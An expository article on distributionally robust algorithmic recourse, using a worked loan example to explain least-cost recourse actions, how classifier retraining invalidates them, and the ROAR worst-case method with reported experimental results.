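# Distributionally robust algorithmic recourse: advice that still works after the classifier changes

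## What recourse means for a person a classifier has refused

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by changing things within their control. The term comes from machine learning research and applies wherever lenders, employers or public agencies let a statistical model decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. In practice recourse takes the form of advice, as when a lender turns down an applicant and tells them which changes would lead to approval. Distributionally robust algorithmic recourse aims to give advice that will probably still work even if the lender has retrained its model on different data by the time the applicant returns.

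The model is a classifier, a rule that sorts each case into one of two classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It uses numbers describing the person, called features, such as income, savings and years of credit history. Much of the research concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Here x is the list of the person's features, followed by a constant 1 whose weight sets the cutoff, and θ (theta) is the list of weights, also called parameters. The lender approves the person when the score θ·x is at least zero.

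### The least costly change that wins approval

Suppose a lender looks only at income and savings, in standardised units where zero is the average and one unit is a standard deviation. It approves when

0.6·income + 0.8·savings − 1 ≥ 0.

An applicant with income 0.5 and savings 0.25, the point (0.5, 0.25), scores 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.5, and the lender refuses. What should the lender tell the applicant to do?

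Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, gave this question the form that most later work uses. Call the applicant's present profile x0. A recourse action is the changed profile x that the lender advises the applicant to reach. Its cost c(x, x0) is a number standing for the effort of getting there. Actionability constraints limit which features may change and in which direction, and A(x0) is the set of profiles that respect them. The problem is then least cost subject to approval:

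minimise c(x, x0) over all x in A(x0), subject to θ·x ≥ 0.

An action is valid if the classifier approves the new profile.

The answer depends on how one measures cost. One measure is the l2 cost, or straight-line distance. The score rises fastest in the direction of the weights, (0.6, 0.8), and because that vector has length 1, each unit of movement along it adds one unit of score. The applicant is 0.5 short, so they move 0.5 in that direction, which raises income by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and savings by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The new profile, (0.8, 0.65), scores 0.48 + 0.52 − 1 = 0, which is just enough.

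The l1 cost adds up the sizes of the separate changes. A unit of savings and a unit of income add equally to this cost, but the unit of savings raises the score by 0.8 and the unit of income by only 0.6. The applicant therefore minimizes the cost by changing only savings, which must rise by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

| Action | New profile (income, savings) | l2 cost | l1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both | (0.8, 0.65) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
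| Raise savings alone | (0.5, 0.875) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Raise income alone | (1.333, 0.25) | 0.833 | 0.833 |

If a standard deviation of savings is £8,000, the l1 advice is to save another £5,000. Its advantage is that it gives one instruction rather than two.

Neither measure captures how much effort a change takes. Ustun and colleagues prefer to measure changes in population percentiles, and one of their cost functions treats raising income from the 90th to the 95th percentile as harder than raising it from the 50th to the 55th. This is an improvement, but it still assigns the same difficulty to everyone who starts at the same point. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020) that some students find it easy to raise a test score and hard to raise a grade average, while others find the opposite, and that the algorithm usually cannot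 tell them apart.

The constraints need to be specified as carefully as the cost. Some features cannot change, and others can change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Some features also change together. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an applicant who waits two years to lengthen their account history and so also becomes two years older. Constraints can increase the cost of recourse. If the loan applicant can raise savings to at most 0.5, income must rise to 1.0 to make up the difference, and the l1 cost increases from 0.625 to 0.75.

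Ustun and colleagues treated debt as something people can reduce, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that an American with a large student loan at a high interest rate may never pay it down, and can rarely shed it in bankruptcy. One remedy is to ask each person what they can change. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) let people mark the features they cannot change (a hard constraint) and rank the others by difficulty (a soft one). They found that hard constraints conflict with the aim of giving everybody recourse. As the constraints describe people's lives more accurately, more people turn out to have no way of reaching approval.

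### Explanations, appeals and changes nobody can make

A refusal letter can be accurate and still leave the applicant unsure what to change. In the United States, lenders must send rejected applicants a notice giving the principal reason for the denial. If that reason is low savings, the applicant does not know how much more they need or whether saving more would be enough.

European law has moved closer to recourse. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on an Austrian case, describes a mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the firm that makes such an assessment must explain how it used the customer's data, and that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. "With savings of 0.875 you would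 have been approved" is a statement of that kind. But the Court's stated purpose is to let the customer understand and challenge the decision, and the right to an explanation does not guarantee approval if the customer returns with those savings.

A person appeals when they think the decision rests on a mistake. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano contrast a person who really has defaulted on several loans with a person whose file records a default that never happened. The second person needs somebody with the authority to correct the file, and telling them to save another £5,000 would compound the wrong. Since the lender often cannot tell the two apart, they suggest a letter that covers both cases by describing a profile the lender would accept. Anyone who already fits the profile should contact the relevant authority, and anyone who doesn't has until a given date to make the changes. They count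 appeal as part of recourse in a broad sense, but the technical literature mostly deals with people whose files are correct.

Recourse is hardest to distinguish from a counterfactual explanation, which states how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have succeeded on £45,000. That explanation also works as advice, but others don't because they call for changes a person can't make. The same researchers trained a small neural network to predict first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score, then asked what would bring each of five students up to the average prediction. For the two black students, the answer was a higher exam score and being white.

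A counterfactual that changes a person's race is useless as advice but valuable as evidence, because it exposes a prediction that depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, does not prove that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. Only the third aim is recourse, and they tie it to models that stay much the same over time. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, use the now usual definitions. A counterfactual is any profile the classifier approves, a feasible counterfactual also respects the actionability and causal constraints, and a recourse is a feasible counterfactual that also lies near the person's present profile and changes few features.

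### When no action works

Ustun and colleagues worked out when a linear classifier leaves a refused person without recourse, assuming it approves some people and refuses others. If people can change every feature freely, everyone has recourse, since a refused person can in principle copy the profile of an approved one. If the features have no upper or lower limits, a single changeable feature with a non-zero weight is enough, since the person can change it as much as necessary. When features have limits and at least one is immutable, some people may have no recourse. In the loan example, if the applicant's income is fixed at 0.5 and savings cannot exceed 0.5, the best score within reach is 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.3, so the lender will refuse the applicant for as long as it uses this classifier.

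Their own example is more troubling because it involves no modelling error. Each person has d yes-or-no features and repays with probability 1 / (1 + exp(α − number of yeses)). The most accurate classifier possible approves when the number of yeses reaches α. If α is above d − 1, approval requires a yes on every feature, so anyone with a no on an immutable feature can never be approved. Suppose d = 3, α = 2.5, and one feature is "has never defaulted". Someone who once defaulted but has a yes on the other two features repays with probability 0.38. The classifier is right that such people are more likely to default than to repay, but it also permanently shuts out the 38 in every hundred who would have repaid.

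Kothari and colleagues also show that an accurate classifier can leave people without recourse. Their example is a table of 150 past applicants with two features, whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Both features can change from no to yes but not back. The most accurate classifier refuses only the 42 people with a yes on both, 15 of whom repay. None of the 42 can change either feature, so they have no way to get approved.

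Ustun and colleagues trained a series of realistic credit models on data from 30,000 credit-card customers, varying a standard setting that pushes a model to use fewer features. Accuracy barely changed, but only some settings gave every customer recourse, and the median change a customer needed to make, measured as the largest percentile shift in any one feature, ranged from 0.20 to 0.39. They traced the missing recourse to one immutable feature, whether the customer had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with whether the customer had defaulted recently, which can change over time. So a lender that looks only at accuracy may pick a model that leaves people without recourse when an almost equally accurate one would not.

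### Two ways to find an action

Ustun and colleagues compute recourse with integer programming, which optimises over whole-number choices. They define a grid of permitted values for each changeable feature, and on/off variables select one value per feature or leave it unchanged. Each option has a precomputed cost. The program minimises the total cost while requiring the weighted changes to make up the shortfall in score, which is 0.5 for the loan applicant. In their experiments, a solver took under a tenth of a second to return either the lowest-cost action on the grid or a proof that none exists. The proof is reliable as long as the grid includes the end points of each feature's range.

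Solving the program repeatedly, each time ruling out the combination of features just found, produces a list of alternatives called a flipset. One customer in the credit-card data could be approved by raising their latest payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance. The method's main limitation is that it needs a linear classifier.

Wachter and colleagues had a method for almost any classifier that one can train by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the person's features instead, minimising

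λ·(f(x) − y′)² + d(x0, x),

where f(x) is the model's output, y′ the desired output and d a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far. One solves this repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. Take the loan applicant with a target score of zero and squared straight-line distance as d. At λ = 1 the method moves them 0.25, half the distance they need. At λ = 9 it moves them 0.45, and at λ = 99, 0.495. It creeps up on the boundary from the refused side, so in practice one has to aim slightly past zero.

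Wachter and colleagues recommend an l1 distance for d that divides each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies, which tends to produce advice about only one or two features. The method handles discrete features poorly. In the law-school demonstration, it returned a race of 0.3 for one student and −0.3 for another, until Wachter and colleagues forced the variable to be 0 or 1. Kothari and colleagues call an output that breaks the constraints a loophole, and argue that gradient methods will return loopholes whenever the constraints involve discrete features. A search that finds no recourse also doesn't prove that none exists. Where it applies, the integer program is clearly the better tool for a lender that wants to know whether anyone has no recourse.

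### Why recourse is supposed to matter

Most of the technical papers assume that recourse is good. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that it is, roughly as follows.

1. A good human life involves long-range planning, in which one step is the means to the next. Someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family.
2. It makes sense to plan like this only if one can trust that, when a crucial step fails, there will be some way to put it right.
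3. Algorithms and bureaucracies now control many of the crucial steps, and they are not infallible.
4. So people need more than the reversal of one bad decision. They need to be in a position to reverse such decisions across the range of ways that things might go wrong.

Step 4 uses an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls goods of this sort modally robust. A friend favours you now and would go on favouring you if circumstances changed, and that second condition makes friendship worth more than a series of favours. Recourse is supposed to be worth more than a single reversed decision for the same reason. For readers who dislike the appeal to benefits, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reach the same conclusion through a Kantian argument that dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own ends and direct one's own life, and that recourse protects this capacity.

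The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is plausible if not read too strictly. People do make plans on uncertain prospects, and applying to another lender may serve them as well as recourse from the first. But the premise does support the claim that advice must be dependable to be of much use, since a person cannot safely plan around an instruction that might fail to produce the loan.

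One objection is that recourse distracts from making people's lives less precarious, which would make a refused loan matter less. Recourse also puts the work of repair on those with the least time and money. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano answer that one can pursue both reforms, and that recourse already exists but is badly distributed, since the wealthy can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket dismissed. This reply is fair, but it doesn't make a burdensome instruction easier to follow. They accept this when they propose a limit on how burdensome a recommended change can be, beyond which the lender should tell the person that the change is probably too onerous to pursue.

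Another objection is that the advice may get a person approved without making them more creditworthy, because the formula requires only approval. Suppose the loan applicant borrows £5,000 from a cousin, keeps it in a savings account until the lender says yes, and then gives it back. The action is valid and cheap, but the applicant is no more likely to repay the loan than before. Ustun and colleagues recognise that advice which flips the prediction without improving a person's ability to repay may harm someone who would default, because it leaves them with a debt they cannot service.

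Not every such manoeuvre is wrong. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a tool for screening job applicants that favoured people named Jared, and they think gaming a classifier may be justified when it rewards something that should not count. Savings, by contrast, are plausibly relevant to repayment. But the weight of 0.8 reflects only that savers repaid more often in the past data, so it can't show whether saving more would cause this applicant to become a better borrower.

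Ustun and colleagues suggest listing every action that wins approval and keeping those that are also likely to improve the real outcome, using a causal model or an estimate of effects from past data. Recourse seems to need something like this if it is to help applicants, since a loan that ends in default does not help them keep a car, hold a job or support a family. This is much harder than finding the nearest approved profile, because the lender would have to know what happens to people who follow its advice.

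## How a change in the data undoes the advice

An applicant who intends to repay can follow the lender's advice exactly and still be refused a second time. The lender based its advice on its classifier's current weights, which it derived from records of past loans. When those records change, the weights usually change too.

### From new records to a second refusal

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Can I Still Trust You?*, describe how this happens. In the loan example the steps are as follows.

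1. The lender trains a classifier on its records, refuses the applicant and advises them to reach (0.8, 0.65).
2. While the applicant saves, the distribution of the data changes. This is data shift.
3. The lender retrains on newer records and gets different parameters. This is model shift.
4. The new parameters move the boundary, the line of profiles that score exactly zero.
5. The applicant returns with the profile (0.8, 0.65), which now lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

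Suppose a recession makes people at every level of income and savings more likely to default, and retraining raises the cutoff from 1 to 1.1. The applicant now scores 0.48 + 0.52 − 1.1 = −0.1. If instead the cutoff stays at 1 but savings predict repayment less well, so that their weight falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the applicant scores 0.48 + 0.39 − 1 = −0.13 and needs about another £1,700 in savings to reach the cutoff.

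Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, produced both kinds of movement with artificial data. They drew 1,000 points from two clouds, one of refused cases and one of approved cases. Moving the centre of the refused cloud along one feature tilted the boundary, much like the lower savings weight. Spreading out the refused cloud moved the boundary without tilting it, like the higher cutoff. The larger either change was, the fewer recourse actions still worked after retraining.

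### Why the cheapest action is the most fragile

The profile (0.8, 0.65) fails both times because it only just reaches the boundary. The table compares it with the other two actions that do the same, and with a fourth that goes 0.2 beyond the boundary.

| Action | l2 cost | Score now | Cutoff rises to 1.1 | Savings weight falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both, to (0.8, 0.65) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
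| Raise savings alone, to (0.5, 0.875) | 0.625 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.175 |
| Raise income alone, to (1.333, 0.25) | 0.833 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Raise both further, to (0.92, 0.81) | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A least-cost action stops at the boundary if it can, since going further would cost more. Write the later parameters as θ + δ, where δ (delta) is the change. The later score is θ·x + δ·x, and θ·x is zero for an action on the boundary, so the later score is just δ·x. If the future parameters scatter symmetrically about the present ones, δ·x is as likely to be negative as positive, and the later model rejects the person about half the time. This holds however small the change is, even if retraining alters the parameters only in the third decimal place.

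An action's margin, θ·x divided by the length of x, protects it when the classifier changes. Suppose each parameter, including the cutoff, moves independently by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The profile (0.92, 0.81) has a margin of 0.126 and fails about 10% of the time, compared with 50% for (0.8, 0.65). Raising income alone has the highest cost of any action in the table but adds no margin.

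Stopping on the boundary is risky even when the classifier stays the same, because an applicant who ends up £50 short of the savings target is still rejected. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) treats imperfect execution as a separate problem from model shift, but moving further past the boundary helps with both.

Real changes often move the boundary in one direction. In a recession it moves against everybody, so all the people who changed just enough to reach the old boundary are rejected together. An average failure rate of one half could therefore mean that a lender rejects half of its returning applicants each time it retrains, or that it rejects all of them every other time.

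### Cost and the probability of failure

Rawal and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between how far an action moves a person and how likely it is to fail. They split this distance into the part up to the boundary and the part beyond it, and assume that the first part is, on average, the same for short and long moves. Longer moves therefore go further past the boundary on average, which makes them less likely to fail.

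The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which need not hold for any particular applicant, as the income-only action shows. Their own experiments fit the narrower claim about margin better. Using records of bail decisions, they varied the step size of the gradient search for an action. Smaller steps found actions that required less change, and more of these failed. But distance past the boundary predicted failure better than the amount of change did.

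They also derive a lower bound on the probability of failure, for a boundary that moves a distance m against applicants without tilting. A gradient search stops soon after it crosses the boundary. If the chance of stopping, ρ (rho), is the same at every point beyond it, the distances past the boundary follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ρ. An action fails if its distance is less than m, and the probability of that is

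1 − e^(−ρm).

For a linear classifier, this is the exact probability that an action fails, and Rawal and colleagues argue that it is the minimum for a curved boundary. If the boundary moves by 0.1, 86% of actions fail when they overshoot by an average of 0.05, and 39% fail when the average is 0.2.

The constant chance of stopping is not very realistic. A search that takes fixed steps cannot overshoot by more than one step. An exact solver may not overshoot at all, and then any movement against applicants makes every action fail. The formula is more useful for showing that failure depends on the ratio of movement to overshoot than for forecasting.

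Upadhyay and colleagues derive another lower bound, for normally distributed data. It does not depend on the size of the shift, so it cannot hold for very small shifts, which would invalidate almost none of the advice.

### Corrections, time and place

Rawal and colleagues tested three ways a lender's data might change. In a data correction, someone fixes errors in the records. In a temporal shift, the world changes and newer records replace older ones. In a geospatial shift, an organisation takes a model to a new place and retrains it on local data.

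Some changes in the data are easier to foresee than others. An organisation that expands into another country knows that it will soon retrain its classifier, and could tell applicants so. Drift over time is harder to foresee, and it matters more the longer a person takes to act. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) also consider changes in the pool of applicants, which the advice itself can cause when many people follow it.

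For each change, Rawal and colleagues trained one classifier on the initial data and another on the updated data. They generated actions for everyone the initial classifier refused, using both the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, then checked how many of those actions the updated classifier accepted. They assumed everyone carried out the advice perfectly and let every feature change, even race, so their rates measure how fragile the advice is, not how many real people it would have failed.

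| Change in the data | Failures, gradient method | Failures, integer program |
|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions from 1978, then from 1980 | 81.4% | 98.8% |
| School grades from Jordan, then from Jordan and Kuwait | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| School grades from Kuwait, then from Jordan and Kuwait | 39.4% | 83.6% |
| German credit records, then a corrected version, approving at a predicted repayment probability of 0.5 | 3.9% | 11.2% |
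| The same correction, with a cutoff meant to approve 100 of 1,000 applicants | 78% | 65% |

All of these classifiers were logistic regressions, a common kind of linear classifier. The school rates are based on only 66 to 116 students each, while the bail rates are based on more than 6,000 people.

The German credit results are the most instructive because the two rows used the same correction and differed only in how strict the lender's cutoff was. Most of the advice still worked under the lenient cutoff, but most of it failed under the strict one. Rawal and colleagues kept the strict cutoff fixed when they changed the model, whereas a bank with a fixed sum to lend would probably move it too.

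A poor 1978 classifier does not seem to explain why the bail advice failed. When Rawal and colleagues retrained the classifier on larger and larger shares of the 1978 data, the failure rate showed no trend. In further experiments with six kinds of model, the 1978 logistic regression was 94% accurate on the data from both years, yet 97% to 98% of its recourse actions failed, so an institution that monitored only accuracy would have missed the failures.

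The failure rates in that round also varied widely by model. On the same bail data, under 1% of actions failed with random forests, which combine many decision trees. With support vector machines, another kind of classifier, the failure rate was 3% for the integer program's actions and 100% for the gradient method's. A few of the rates mean little because, for example, the 100% failure rate on the German data comes from a single recourse action.

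Upadhyay and colleagues used three datasets closer to the loan example. The German credit data again represent correction, 2,102 small-business loans made in California between 1989 and 2012 represent drift over time, and 649 students at two Portuguese schools represent a change of place. With logistic regression and l1 cost, the failure rates for ordinary recourse were as follows.

| Data | Gradient method | Integer program |
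|---|---|---|
| German credit (correction) | 46% | 47% |
| US small-business loans (time) | 69% | 84% |
| Portuguese students (place) | 71% | 57% |

With neural networks, the gradient method's actions failed about half the time on all three datasets. Symmetrical scatter would give that result, but other patterns could produce the same average.

After the German data were corrected, 4% to 11% of actions failed at the ordinary cutoff in one study, and nearly half failed in the other. The difference might come from how far past the boundary each search stopped. Neither figure can serve as a general failure rate for corrected data. Both studies found that ordinary recourse often fails when the data come from a different time or place.

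An applicant's features can also change over time. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) keeps the classifier fixed while people's features follow a trend. It adds trends to a realistic loan dataset, so that income, for example, rises and falls with the job market. Among the actions from methods that ignore time, 78% to 92% were valid at step 50 of the simulation, but only 7% to 39% were valid by step 100. The applicant in the loan example would have the same problem if they reached an income of 0.8 and their employer then cut their hours.

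### Another model from the same data

Advice can fail even when nothing in the world has changed. A neural network starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed, so a new seed gives a slightly different network. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on six datasets covering credit and medicine. For each dataset, they trained a base network, generated actions from it, and tested those actions on 100 networks trained with other seeds and 100 networks each trained without one of the records.

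They found that actions chosen for the smallest l2 cost failed 30% to 77% of the time after a change of seed, depending on the dataset. Leaving out one record made 27% to 64% of them fail. Such high rates are less surprising for actions that sit on the boundary, where any change can make them fail.

Black and colleagues also tested whether higher-cost actions are safer. A linear classifier has one boundary, so moving directly away from it always adds margin. A neural network's boundary bends, so someone who moves away from one part of it may approach another. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, one method's actions had an average cost of 0.75 and failed 24% of the time after a change of seed, while another's had an average cost of 2.65 and failed 72% of the time. Across the six datasets, cost explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in failure. Stable actions did tend to have a higher cost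 than the minimum, so some extra cost seems necessary, but it isn't sufficient.

A linear classifier like the one in the loan example usually has a single best fit, so a new seed makes little difference. But it can have many rivals that fit almost as well, and a lender might adopt one of them after a minor change in its training settings. Researchers call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, define it as every set of parameters whose loss (the measure of error that training minimises) is within a small amount ε of the lowest possible. They approximate it by

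½ (θ′ − θ)ᵀ H (θ′ − θ) ≤ ε,

where θ is the best fit, θ′ is a rival, and H is a matrix recording how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θ. Where the loss rises steeply, near-best models must have almost the same weight. Where it is nearly flat, their weights can differ a lot.

Suppose the steepness is 2 for the income weight and 0.5 for the savings weight, with no interaction between them, and the lender tolerates an extra loss of 0.01. If only one weight changes at a time, the income weight can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the savings weight anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0. The savings weight could therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.6, the change that led to the applicant's rejection earlier, with the same records and almost the same fit.

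Testing advice on a few retrained models can understate this problem. Turbal and colleagues used a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO to test an existing method that aims for stable advice. For 83% of people, the advice still worked on every network they retrained with a different seed. When they instead perturbed the original network's weights, keeping the loss within 10% of the original, the advice worked on every resulting network for at most 1% of people.

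### Uncertainty about data and uncertainty about parameters

A lender planning ahead could predict next year's records or predict next year's weights directly. For a fixed recourse action, knowing the weights is in principle enough, because whether (0.8, 0.65) wins approval depends on the records only through the weights. A lender that knew the probability of every possible future dataset could retrain on each one and calculate the probability that the action fails.

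No lender knows those probabilities, so most robust methods start from an assumed range or distribution of classifier weights. This makes the computation much easier but ignores some of what the lender does know.

A range that lets each weight vary separately loses information about which weights move together. If income and savings are closely related among past borrowers, the lender can often shift weight from one to the other without harming the fit. The savings weight might then fall to 0.6 while the income weight rises to 0.8, and the applicant at (0.8, 0.65) would score 0.64 + 0.39 − 1 = 0.03 and get the loan. The range also includes the case where only the savings weight falls, even if the data make that unlikely. The matrix H keeps some of this information because it comes from the training data, but it describes only the present records and doesn't reflect changes that a future recession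 would cause.

A range of possible weights also leaves out why the weights changed. A savings weight of 0.6 could come from corrected records, a recession or a change in the training settings. A lender that has just found thousands of miscoded defaults has a good idea which way its cutoff will move, but a range centred on the present weights allows equal movement in both directions.

The scale is also hard to interpret. A lender can estimate what share of its records contain errors, but it has no obvious way to judge whether 0.1, the value Upadhyay and colleagues use for their real datasets, is a sensible limit on how far a weight can move. A given share of errors also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of movement in the weights, since Black and colleagues undid so much advice by removing one record.

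Finally, a range of weights does not account for changes in the applicant. De Toni and colleagues bound the expected change in a linear classifier's score by the sum of two terms, one that grows with the change in the weights and one that grows with the change in the person's features. A method that considers only the weights can reduce the risk from the first term as far as needed by recommending larger changes, but the applicant whose hours have been cut can still be refused.

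## Guarding against the worst future classifier in a set

One way to make advice last is to plan for many future classifiers at once. The lender chooses a set of parameter values that its classifier might plausibly have after retraining, called an uncertainty set, and looks for an action that would get the applicant approved under all of them. Planning for the worst case in this set, regardless of how probable each member is, is called robust optimisation.

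Upadhyay and colleagues applied this idea to recourse in a method called ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse). They consider two kinds of uncertainty set around the current parameters θ. A box lets each parameter change by up to a fixed amount, regardless of the others. A norm ball limits the overall size of the parameter change δ. If the limit is r in l2 (straight-line) length, one parameter can change by the full r only if the others stay fixed.

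### The min-max objective

ROAR chooses the action x that solves

minimise over x in A(x0): [ the maximum over δ in the set of ℓ((θ + δ)·x) ] + λ·c(x, x0).

The loss ℓ is high when a classifier refuses x and low when it approves x comfortably, and λ sets how much the cost matters. The inner maximum picks out the worst classifier for a given action, and the outer minimum picks the action whose worst case is best. The algorithm alternates between the two:

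1. Start at the person's present profile.
2. Find the parameters in the set that give the current profile the highest loss.
3. Hold those parameters fixed and move the profile a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss plus the weighted cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops improving.

For the loan applicant at (0.5, 0.25) and an l2 ball with r = 0.1, the worst parameters are an income weight of 0.556, a savings weight of 0.778 and a cutoff of 1.087, which lower the score from −0.5 to −0.61. The first step therefore raises income and savings roughly in the ratio 0.556 to 0.778. The worst parameters depend on the profile, so the algorithm has to find them again after each step.

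### The margin condition for linear classifiers

With a linear classifier, a formula replaces the search in step 2. Among all changes of length r or less, the change in score, δ·x, is lowest when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to x, and its value is then −r times the length of x. So every classifier in the ball approves x exactly when

θ·x ≥ r·‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, including its constant 1. In other words, the action's margin must be at least r.

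Suppose the applicant moves a distance t in the direction (0.6, 0.8), as before. The score is t − 0.5 and the squared length of x is t² + t + 1.3125, so the condition with r = 0.1 is

t − 0.5 ≥ 0.1·√(t² + t + 1.3125).

The two sides are equal at t ≈ 0.655, compared with 0.5 for an action that stops on the boundary. The new profile is (0.893, 0.774). The extra distance means about £1,000 more in savings and a somewhat higher income. The lowest-cost action relies slightly more on savings, but the difference in cost is under 0.001.

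This profile still passes after the recession that raised the cutoff to 1.1, since that change has length 0.1 and lies on the edge of the ball. The drop in the savings weight from 0.8 to 0.6 has length 0.2 and lies well outside the ball. The profile still passes after that drop, but only by luck, since its score is almost exactly zero and a slightly larger drop would make it fail.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. The table uses a limit of 0.1 throughout.

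| Uncertainty set | Condition for approval by every member | l2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| l1 ball (the changes add up to at most 0.1) | θ·x ≥ 0.1 × the largest entry of x | 0.600 |
| l2 ball (the change has length at most 0.1) | θ·x ≥ 0.1 × the length of x | 0.655 |
| Box (each parameter changes by at most 0.1) | θ·x ≥ 0.1 × the sum of the entries of x | 0.785 |

The entries of x are all positive here, but in general the conditions use their absolute values. The box requires the largest change from the applicant because it lets every parameter move against them by the full amount at once.

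### What ROAR achieved in tests

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the same corrected German credit data, small-business loans and Portuguese school records on which ordinary recourse had failed. They allowed the classifier's parameters to change by up to 0.1. For logistic regression with l1 cost, the average costs and future validity were as follows.

| Shift | Gradient method: cost | Future validity | Integer program: cost | Future validity | ROAR: cost | Future validity |
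|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.02 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 3.13 | 0.94 |
| Time | 3.57 | 0.31 | 1.50 | 0.16 | 3.14 | 0.98 |
| Place | 8.37 | 0.29 | 5.29 | 0.43 | 10.88 | 0.67 |

ROAR's actions also kept a current validity of at least 0.99. Their cost rose threefold on the German data, but on the small-business loans it was lower than the gradient method's.

These are large gains, but it's hard to tell how much of them the uncertainty set produced. ROAR trades loss against cost instead of strictly enforcing the margin condition, and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), keeps falling long after the score passes zero. In the loan example with l2 cost and λ = 0.1, ROAR's objective is lowest at a cost of about 2.9, far beyond the 0.655 that the ball requires. Without the uncertainty set, the cost at the same λ is still 2.7. Upadhyay and colleagues picked λ to maximise current validity,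 which tends to favour small values and long moves. One of their comparisons also suggests that long moves can give high future validity without an uncertainty set. MINT, a method that follows a causal graph and ignores model shift, reached a future validity of 0.93 on the corrected German data, at a cost of 4.73.

The small-business result is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, probably because their features included the date and amount of a charge-off. A lender records these only after a loan has gone bad, so no applicant could act on them.

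### Two theorems and their limits

Upadhyay and colleagues also prove two results about linear classifiers without a cutoff term. One is the lower bound on failure that ignores the size of the shift. It assumes that people and recourse actions follow the same normal distribution. Let z be the average score divided by its standard deviation, and suppose that the shift lowers z. Then for any β ≥ 1, the probability that the present classifier approves an action and the later one refuses it is supposed to be at least

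½·√(2e/π)·(√(β − 1)/β)·e^(−βz²/2).

The proof writes this probability as the difference between two terms, one for each classifier, and then drops the term it should subtract. If z falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the bound with β = 2 is 33%, while the full expression in the proof gives 0.4%. The assumption that actions are spread out like the population is also odd, since least-cost actions cluster on the boundary.

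The other theorem limits the extra cost of robust advice. It assumes l2 cost, ordinary actions x′ that follow the same distribution as the population, with mean μ, and a largest possible distance D between any two profiles. With probability at least 1 − η, the robust action x″ then satisfies

c(x″, x0) ≤ c(x′, x0) + α·(θ + δ)·μ / (λ‖θ + δ‖) + D·√(½ ln(1/η)),

where δ is the worst shift and α is a constant between 0 and 1. But no action can cost more than D in the first place, and the last term alone exceeds D whenever η is below about 0.135. So if the middle term is not negative, the bound excludes nothing at any confidence level above 87%. How much robustness costs is therefore an empirical question.

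### Neural networks and local approximation

The margin condition needs a linear score, which a neural network does not have. ROAR handles this with LIME, a technique for explaining a complicated model near one case. LIME generates profiles around the person's own, records what the network predicts for each, and fits a linear model to those predictions, counting nearby profiles more heavily. ROAR then treats the linear model's weights as θ and looks for the worst change to them.

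The approximation is best near the refused profile, but the recourse action may lie some distance away. On the corrected German data, the present network already rejected 22% of ROAR's actions, and ROAR's future validity was 0.72, against 0.47 for the gradient method, which uses the network directly. ROAR's future validity was 0.97 on both of the other datasets, though its average cost on the school records rose from 10.09 to 21.05. The uncertainty set is also harder to interpret here, because retraining changes the network's weights, and a limit of 0.1 on the stand-in's weights does not correspond to any particular limit on the network's.

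### The charge of over-caution

A worst-case method bases its advice entirely on the least favourable classifier in the set, however unlikely that classifier is. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, object that the advice may require a large change to the person's present profile, and that there may be no action that satisfies all the models if their approval regions do not overlap.

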